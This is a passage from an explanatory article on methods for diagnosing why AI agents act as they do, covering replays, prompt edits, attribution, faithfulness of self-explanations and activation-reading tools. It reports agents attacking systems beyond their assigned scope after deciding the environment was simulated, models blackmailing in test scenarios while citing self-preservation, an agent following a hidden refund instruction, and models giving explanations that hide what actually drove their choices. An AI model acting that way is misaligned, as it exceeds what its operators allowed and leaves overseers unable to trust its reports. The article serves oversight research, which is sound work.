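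Replaying a run without edits also shows how often the model does the same thing again. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name, which had reassured Anthropic in July. In replays from that point, lasting up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5%. Its earlier conclusion that the internet was a replica was much more typical, recurring in 75% of replays.

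If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of 10 actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, since $1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43$. If a model that has continued once is likely to continue again, it could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model's decision to stop did depend on the evidence. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model stopped every time when the opening described the situation as real, 14% of the time when the opening was neutral, and never when the opening described a simulation. The neutral opening is the fairest comparison for the other two, because any inserted text might change what the model does.

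Anthropic also tested a possible fix by changing the instructions to give the model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started when the model's target had just gone down, it always used the command within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

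### What the agent has already done

Anthropic also inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. It never stopped without a reminder. The researchers suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it. They saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

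Any replay that starts in the middle of a run can have this problem. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that they had written for it. The other models they studied didn't do this. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolates the effect in ordinary conversations by changing one of the assistant's earlier replies and replaying the user's later messages unchanged.

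For the refund, this affects where to cut. The agent made two model calls before it paid, requesting the account record in the first and the payment in the second. Suppose the manager cut just before the second call and deleted the note. Anything the agent wrote in the first call would remain, and if that included "I'll honour the waiver once I've checked the account", the note would still influence the decision.

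The leftover text can still influence the agent even if it doesn't mention the note. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a small reasoning model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 problems on which the hint worked, and for each took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the opening of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to stop and reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning.

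The manager should therefore start the replay just before the first model call that included the note, as in the table of 60 replays. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does the same for agents that search documents. It deletes one of ten retrieved documents and replays from that step, keeping everything before it identical to the original run. When the refund agent requests the account record during the replay, the harness can return the recorded one.

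### Edits that change more than one thing

Deleting the note also means the agent's memory search finds nothing, which might itself make the agent more cautious. The manager could replace the note with a harmless one, such as the customer's preferred delivery time, and see whether refunds still drop to about 3 in 20.

Aditya and Gerson consider edits to the prompt or environment by far their most effective way to verify a hypothesis about a model's motive, but they warn that it can be hard to tell what an edit changes. In one of their tests, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used the product to watch and target a population. The model disclosed this in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Swapping the board for a landlord changes the recipient's financial interest, authority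 and relationship to the company all at once, so comparing only those two could not show which of these mattered. Aditya and Gerson concluded that financial exposure was relevant because the rates were also low for the reporter and the regulator, who could act on an ethical complaint but had no money at stake.

Testing several versions of the same edit also helps with simpler behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built CHIVE, a system in which a language model finds odd behaviour, edits the prompt and resamples, usually with 30 responses per version. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and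 "lower", also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. With this many names tested, it is hard to attribute the effect to an accidental feature of one edit.

Some behaviour changes after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose protagonist changed from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. In their evaluation, they counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the behaviour by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The manager can check for this instability by rewording something irrelevant, such as the greeting in the agent's instructions. If that alone cuts refunds from 17 in 20 to 9 in 20, the result for the note is much weaker evidence that the note mattered.

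#### Text the model wouldn't have written

A model may ignore edits to its reasoning if it would never have written those words itself. Macar and colleagues studied this in a test scenario where models used private information to blackmail someone. At selected points in the reasoning, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or another option. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other models or from another run of the same model had very little effect on how often the models went on to blackmail. The researchers then resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning itself. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. So when a handwritten sentence has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the thought it expresses doesn't matter.

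Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may write it again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer returned. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. The models had given self-preservation as a reason for their actions, but, like the refund agent's nine years, it seems to have had little influence on what they did.

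### Causes that act together

When Kimi K2.5 read the original files, it disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered this to 35%, and no other single change had more than about a third of that effect. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several factors together. Moving the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden changed the rate only after they had removed some of the stronger factors, so someone who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country was irrelevant.

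To look for this in the refund case, the manager needs a fourth version with neither the note nor the history. Suppose the agent pays in 1 of 20 replays of that version. The note then adds 75 points when the history is missing (5% to 80%) and 70 points when it is present (15% to 85%), or 72.5 on average. The history adds 10 points without the note and 5 with it, or 7.5 on average. The two averages add up to 80 points, the difference between having both items and having neither.

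These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing credit. They are most useful when each cause can substitute for the other. If the agent had paid in 16 of 20 replays when either item alone was missing and in 1 of 20 when both were, removing one at a time would suggest that each added 5 percentage points, but the Shapley values would be 40 points each.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same method to divide responsibility among the steps of a run, and tests it on a simulated run with a known answer. The run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. Rerunning the first step lowers the failure rate by 70 points if the second stays wrong, but by only 21 if the second is rerun as well. Each step's correct share is the average of the two, 45.5 points. The software estimated 44 and 45 for these steps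 and about zero for a third, irrelevant one. The number of versions doubles with each added step, reaching 1,024 for ten steps, so the software tries a random sample of the orders in which steps can be added.

### Finding the step that settled the outcome

Sometimes the investigator doesn't yet have a factor to test and needs to find which step to look at. Shah reruns each step with nothing changed and measures how much the outcome varies. One example is a support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent checks the order, decides to pay, makes the payment and then sends the customer a confirmation. Rerunning the confirmation can't change the outcome, because the refund has already been made. Rerunning the decision can, but so can rerunning the earlier check, because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a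 rerun still makes a clear difference, and calls it the point of commitment.

This locates the step but not the reason for it. In the shop's case, the unedited replays ended in payment 17 times in 20, so the context had largely settled the outcome before the agent's first model call. Shah's rule would point to a decision by the agent, but the shop has to fix a note written 12 days earlier.

Other methods delete a step or replace it with a better one, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys several of them. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible if at least one version turns the failure into a success. This rule can easily identify the wrong step. If the agent would succeed on 10% of reruns anyway and the software tries five versions, an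 irrelevant step has a 41% chance of being counted as responsible. Rerunning the unaltered step five times for comparison would expose this problem.

### Getting the same run twice

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, distinguish several points at which two runs of the same agent can diverge. The model may sample a different token. The provider's servers may compute slightly different probabilities. The harness may retrieve different notes or handle a timeout differently. A database or web page may have changed. Fixing the random seed helps only with the sampling.

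The differences between servers persist even at temperature zero, when the model always takes the most likely token. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab traced them mainly to batching. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Engineers can prevent this, but doing so slows the system down. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation hardly matters for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so it affects close decisions most.

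Resampling can tolerate this kind of randomness, because it affects the edited and unedited replays alike. The manager should run the versions in mixed order on the same day, so that a change by the provider doesn't affect only one version.

Changes in tools and data are harder to deal with. For *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents and tried to reproduce each failure three times at temperature zero.

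| | Restarting the task | Restoring the recorded steps up to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the same failure | 68% | 81% |
| Cases reproduced in all three attempts | 41% | 52% |

Restoring the record helped more when the software could reuse more recorded events. The advantage was about 10 points with only two or three events and 26 points with nine or more. Events after the restored part still varied. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error for the same request during the replay.

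This variation can also make a useless fix appear to work. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and more than half of the 162 repeats failed. In another case, an agent that had failed to find how often New Year's Eve was snowy in Chicago gave the accepted answer, 30%, on a rerun. It still hadn't found the data and said it was relying on general historical patterns. If the shop rewords its instructions and its agent refuses the next late refund, the shop can't assume that the new wording caused the refusal.

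#### Recorded tools and live tools

Replaying with live tools is dangerous as well as unreliable, because replaying the refund could pay the customer again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer choose which parts of a recorded run to take from the record and which to run live. To learn why the agent paid, the manager would run the model live with the recorded tool results. To test a repair, such as a refund tool that rejects orders older than 30 days, the shop would take the model's original request from the record and run the new tool in a sandbox.

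Chawla and Koul tried the second arrangement on six small incidents, including one where the refund amount was taken from the order number. In all six, the tests failed with the faulty tool and passed with the corrected one. Tests that served everything from the record gave the same result for both versions because the new code never ran. The models in these incidents were simulated, so the result doesn't show how consistently a real model would repeat its behaviour. The method also requires that the recorded step have no hidden inputs. For example, a tool that reads the clock may do something different on replay even when the request is identical.

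A replay can reuse recorded tool results only until the agent does something it didn't do in the original run. If the refund agent now asks for the customer's previous complaints, there is no recorded result to return. A language model can make one up, as in Anthropic's longer replays, but Anthropic warns that its simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment and may lead to unrepresentative behaviour. An investigator who only wants to know whether the agent takes a certain action next can stop the replay once the agent has chosen that action or another, before a tool result is needed.

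#### When the model is gone

A provider may have retired the model by the time anyone investigates. OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack soon afterwards. Replaying the run with a similar model is a poor substitute. Anthropic replayed its incidents with nine models. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, while the other eight models held back in between about half and all of them. The internal research model has roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5, but at the point where it was about to attack its target's neighbours, it almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time when put in the same position.

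Such replays can't explain why the original model acted as it did, but they are still useful for deciding whether a newer model would be safer. Anthropic cautions even about that use, because the newer model has to continue from another model's actions. A company that wants to be able to replay runs on the original model should check how long its provider will offer that exact version.

### Cost

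Short prompts are cheap to test. A complete CHIVE investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, costs Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2. Long runs cost more because each replay processes the whole context. At the price they quote for Claude Opus, $5 per million input tokens, 60 replays of a single step with a context of 200,000 tokens would cost about $60 before any discount for repeated text. Even without edits, 20 replays of each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, at an average of 100,000 tokens, would cost about $19,000.

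Investigators therefore have to choose a few steps to replay and a few factors to change, using the transcript, the agent's answers or an attribution score as a guide. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting what a replay would show for each event without running it. These predictions could help investigators decide which steps to replay first, but they are still hypotheses that need testing.

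## How accurate models' accounts of themselves are

Replaying the refund showed that the agent's explanation for it was almost certainly wrong. The manager can't replay every decision but wants to know how often such explanations are right. Measuring this requires a test with many decisions and a score that doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds.

### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

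In a test called counterfactual simulatability, an explanation is good to the extent that it helps a reader predict what the model would do in changed versions of the case. The score is the gain in accuracy over a reader who has no explanation:

$$G = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose the manager prepares 20 changed versions of the refund request. Ten keep the note but make the account three weeks old, and the agent pays in 8 of them. The other ten keep the nine years of orders but drop the note, and the agent pays in 1. A colleague who has seen only the original refund predicts 10 of the 20 decisions correctly. A second colleague has also read the agent's explanation about nine years' custom, so they expect the agent to refuse the new accounts and pay the old ones. They get 3 right, a gain of 15% − 50% = −35 points. A third, told that the note was the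 reason, gets 17 right, a gain of 35 points. (They still miss three because the agent samples its decisions.)

A gain of 35 points is more impressive when the reader started at 60% than at 20%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement, $1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}$. The third colleague's normalised score is 35/50, or 70%.

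The score measures usefulness as well as truth. If the reader would have guessed the reason anyway, a perfectly true explanation gains nothing.

### Where explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit. They also used moral dilemmas about a car that must hit somebody. Each model explained its answer, and five other models predicted its answer to a similar case. For most tasks, the similar cases were real records that differed from the original in at most two details, which avoids medically impossible patients.

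Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped predict its answers. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's explanations reached a normalised score of 36%, while a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 78%.

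In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found larger gains with older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B). The models answered yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and a judge predicted their answers to altered questions. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger one needed less help. A judge could decline to guess, which is probably why the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of questions without explanations. Some of the gain may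 have come only from explanations making the judge more willing to answer.

Human participants also predicted better with explanations. On these simple questions, explanations written after the answer helped the judges about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it.

### An outsider's explanation

These gains don't show that a model has special information about itself, because any sensible explanation of why someone might suspect heart disease would point a reader to chest pain and age. To test for such information, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

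| Models explained | Normalised score with their own explanations | With an outsider's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, the models' own explanations helped more than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of self-knowledge. Part of this advantage could come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models had a small advantage even though they don't write any reasoning first. Explanations from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. If a manager finds an agent's explanation helpful, another model could probably have given most of that help after reading the same case.

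### Where explanations didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues got a much worse result with the odd behaviours that their CHIVE system had collected. They gave a second model, the reader, the full transcript and a claim that some edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and asked whether the claim was true. Then they added the original model's explanation. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the reader's judgements, whether the reader was the small Gemma-3-12B or Claude Opus 4.8.

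A model's account of its choice can be reasonable and still miss the cause. In one case from their collection, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

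*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find for itself a change that would flip its answer. The model labels a film review as positive or negative, or judges whether one sentence follows from another, then tries to flip its answer by editing the text as little as possible. The researchers feed the edited text back in and count how often the answer flips. Among ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, the share of edits that flipped the answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

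This result may simply reflect that larger models are better at turning a good review into a bad one, an edit that would flip most models' answers. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the model to name its key reasons before editing, its edits more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but flipped its answer less often. A manager who asks an agent to list its reasons first may therefore get an answer that looks better but is less accurate.

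| Study | What the models explained | What the reader had without the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | judgments based on a short list of facts | the case and the answer | 11% to 37% of the possible gain |
| Hong and Roth | answers to general-knowledge questions | the question and the answer | gains of about 15 or 30 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | unexpected behaviour in open-ended tasks | the full transcript | no gain |
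| Kalyvas and colleagues | simple classifications, by editing the text | (no reader) | larger models flipped their answers more often |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the tasks. A patient record has a few named details, and an explanation that says which ones mattered covers most of the changed cases. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour that looked unexpected, and its cause was often something nobody would give as a reason, such as a position in a list. The false claims in their study were also hard to dismiss, because the investigating model had selected each one as worth testing.

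The refund shares features with both. It involved only a few relevant items, and people would recognise a note to waive a limit as a reason. But the manager asked about the refund because it was surprising. People seldom ask why an agent did what they expected, so the explanations they request are likely to be less accurate than average.

### Whether a model can observe its own states

A model might still have information about its decision that no reader of the transcript could get, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without having to watch themselves eat. It also describes a language model that, after writing a sentence, could correctly report whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This did not show privileged access, because another model could tell equally well by reading the sentence.

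*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

#### Planted concepts

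*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more direct test, which Anthropic first reported in 2025. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations while it read text in capital letters, subtracted the activations for ordinary text, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Told that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one.

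Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer of the network and the best injection strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that only the detection and the name of the concept could be checked. The model may have invented its description of the thought as "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about its own action. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to consult its earlier internal state rather than only reread the text, though in this case it claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

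#### Detecting something without knowing what

Researchers repeated the first experiment in 2026 with open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Neither reported one when there was none, in 30 and 50 trials. (Such small samples allow a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.)

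The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess a common, concrete word. They also found that an injection makes Qwen more likely to answer yes to strange questions. In one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

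In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned whether models detect injections specifically or just notice that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish altered prompts from injections. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey studied this way, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

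The rates also depend heavily on training and wording. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma-3-27B to features that respond to a disturbance and switch off a default "no" answer. Removing the model's internal direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% of injections to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by having it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model had to detect a concept planted earlier in its context, which is closer to being questioned after the fact.

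#### What the rates mean for a "why" question

Lindsey's 20% comes from experiments that planted a single strong, foreign signal in the model and asked whether anything was there, so it doesn't mean that one in five explanations is true. The refund case had no foreign signal. The note and the account record were both ordinary text and both active in the model's processing, and the manager wants to know which one changed the decision. A model could correctly report that it was representing the note without knowing whether the note affected the decision.

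The models mostly failed to name the planted concept, which is also an easier task than explaining an action. An agent with only a vague signal that something influenced it may well give the most typical answer, as Qwen did with "apple". Asked why it gave a lenient refund, for example, it might say that the customer was loyal.

A denial is even weaker evidence, since changing the prompt could raise detection from almost nothing to 40%. If the agent doesn't mention the note when asked, that is weak evidence, as it is when the agent leaves the note out of its written reasoning.

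People also have trouble explaining their own choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour largely by judging what would plausibly cause it, and so do little better than an observer would. The experiment with *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list is almost the same, and in Mayne and colleagues' study, outsiders' explanations did nearly as well as the models' own. Lederman and Mahowald also compare models with people in the case of planted concepts, where models detect that something is unusual but invent an account of what it is. The resemblance doesn't establish that people and models produce their explanations in the same way.

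### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can reward a model for explanations that predict its behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this for the reasoning a model writes before it answers:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and record the model's reasoning and answer.
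2. Run the same question without the cue.
3. Have a second model read the reasoning and predict the answer without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, and keep a version that leads to a correct prediction.
5. Train the model towards the reasoning that predicted correctly and away from the reasoning that didn't, and repeat.

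The training raised a monitor's score on such cues by about 35 points. (The score is the square root of OpenAI's monitorability score.) Before the training, on one set of logic problems, the monitor caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Afterward it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructions to reason faithfully helped much less.

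The training changes what the model discloses but doesn't stop it from following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. After training, the model writes that people would typically judge this unacceptable and that it will adjust its response to fit the user's view, then answers that it wasn't wrong.

The gains were much smaller outside the planted cues. Predictions improved by only about 2 points on varied questions written by a language model, and on two of the four sets of tasks this came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. Cues that opposed an answer were also difficult. For Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer. If this carried over to the shop, an agent might learn to admit that a note had persuaded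 it to pay but not that one had persuaded it to refuse.

#### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of their prompt edits, using roughly 37,000 to 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. They then asked a kind of question that wasn't in the training data. After a user had stated an opinion about a personal dispute and the model had agreed, the researchers asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion.

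| | "Yes" when the opinion had mattered | "Yes" when it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32% | 3% |

The untrained models gave the same answer every time, so their answers contained no information. Anyone who asked Qwen3-8B about only one case would have got what looked like a frank admission. The reversed pair of questions suggested earlier for the refund agent would expose this repetition.

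Training helped the small model a great deal here and the large one only slightly, but the gains didn't seem to come from giving the models access to their own states. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. An earlier study by Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower test, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs. If it holds, a company could train a separate model to predict its agent and get the same benefit without trusting the agent.

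Training on full explanations had mixed results. The trained models gave confident, specific accounts, which helped weak readers but misled strong ones because the details were often wrong. Retraining a model can also change the behaviour it has learned to explain. In a small trial, Karvonen and colleagues largely prevented this by penalising changes in the model's responses to ordinary prompts.

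### From short questions to long runs

Most of these results come from single exchanges of one prompt and one response. Karvonen and colleagues come closest to testing agents directly. About 9% of their main set of prompts included standing instructions or tools, and they also used simulated conversations in which a second model played the user and made up the tool results. But these prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long, while the Mythos 5 transcript contained 1,881 actions. Anthropic did ask its follow-up questions about long, real runs, but it measured how the answers varied, not how well they helped anybody predict the agent's behaviour.

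The cases with tools suggest how obscure a cause can be. In one, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video service, without naming a channel. Gemma-3-27B looked up "xqc", a well-known streamer's channel. The name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of a different tool, and the behaviour stopped when the researchers changed that default, which suggests that the streamer's fame was not enough to explain the choice. An agent with fifty tools has a lot of similar text in its context.

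*Verify Before You Commit* (2026), citing earlier research, extends the worry about rationalisation to agents' plans and their stated reasons for using tools. Long runs probably make accurate explanation harder, because they contain more possible causes and compaction may remove the decisive one before anyone asks. The agent can also repeat a ready-made explanation from its own earlier messages. The gains in Mayne and colleagues' study therefore probably overstate the value of an agent's explanations.

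The shop can measure this for its own agent. It needs a set of past refunds, changed versions of each, and readers who predict the agent's decisions with no explanation, with the agent's own explanation, or with one written by another model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run, so the shop should sample both the decisions and the explanations more than once. If readers are right about 60% to 70% of the time, the shop needs roughly 170 independent predictions per condition to measure a gain to within 10 percentage points. As with follow-up questions, it is better to add more refunds than to make more changes to each one.

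## Reading a model's internal activations

So far, the shop has studied its agent only through the agent's words and choices. If the agent had a doubt or motive that it never wrote down, the trace won't contain it, and questions may not reveal it. The model's activations might still contain signs of it, and several recent tools try to translate activations into words.

These tools need the model's weights. Anthropic could apply them to its own incidents, but the shop could use them only if its agent ran on an open-weight model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of these tools for open models, covers Qwen3.6-27B. That model has 64 layers (successive stages of processing) and computes 5,120 numbers per token at each layer. If the shop's agent ran on that model, a context of 200,000 tokens would produce more than 65 billion numbers.

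### Scoring single words

The simplest of the tools Anthropic used is the template lens. It measures how closely an activation resembles the model's usual state just before it writes a particular word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built one for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position, which gave $\mu_w$. The template for the word is

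$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all the passages, $\Sigma$ describes how activations normally vary, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting $\mu$ removes what the passages for all words have in common. The inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. An activation $h$ then gets the score $t_w \cdot h$ for that word.

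The lens can only find words on its list. Some words score highly on many transcripts for no apparent reason, so Gurnee and colleagues removed them. When the next word the model wrote was on the list, that word was among the final layer's ten highest-scoring words only 67% of the time.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, tested whether such tools can find a concept that a model needs but doesn't write. For example, one prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model first has to reach the hidden concept, "black hole". Across 2,400 prompts and five open-weight models, the template lens ranked the hidden concept in its top ten 21.7% of the time. Gong and colleagues' method, which has the model propose candidate phrases and then scores them, did so 36.6% or 54.5% of the time, depending on the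 lens it started from.

### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text. They train the two together:

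1. Run the original model on some text and record an activation $h$ at one layer and one token.
2. Insert $h$ into the verbaliser's prompt, where a word would normally go. The verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the explanation. It produces an estimate, $\hat h$.
4. Measure the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to a small one.

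The score for the pair is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor isn't given the activation or the original text, so a good score shows that the explanation carries information about that activation. That information may differ from what the words appear to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so they found little evidence of a code.

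The way training starts is a reason for caution, though. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, without seeing any activations, and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. After learning to match these descriptions to activations, the pair already scored about 0.3 to 0.4. A plausible description of the text can therefore account for a fair part of an explanation's score, and the explanations' style comes from one model's guesses about how models think.

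Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still see two possible advantages of the verbaliser over a follow-up question. The verbaliser gets only one activation, so it can't draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, as a model answering a question can. Its training also rewards it for describing the activation fully, so it might be accurate even when the original model would lie.

### Asking about an activation

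An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as input and answers a question about them. The prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with an activation added at each question mark. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that position:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

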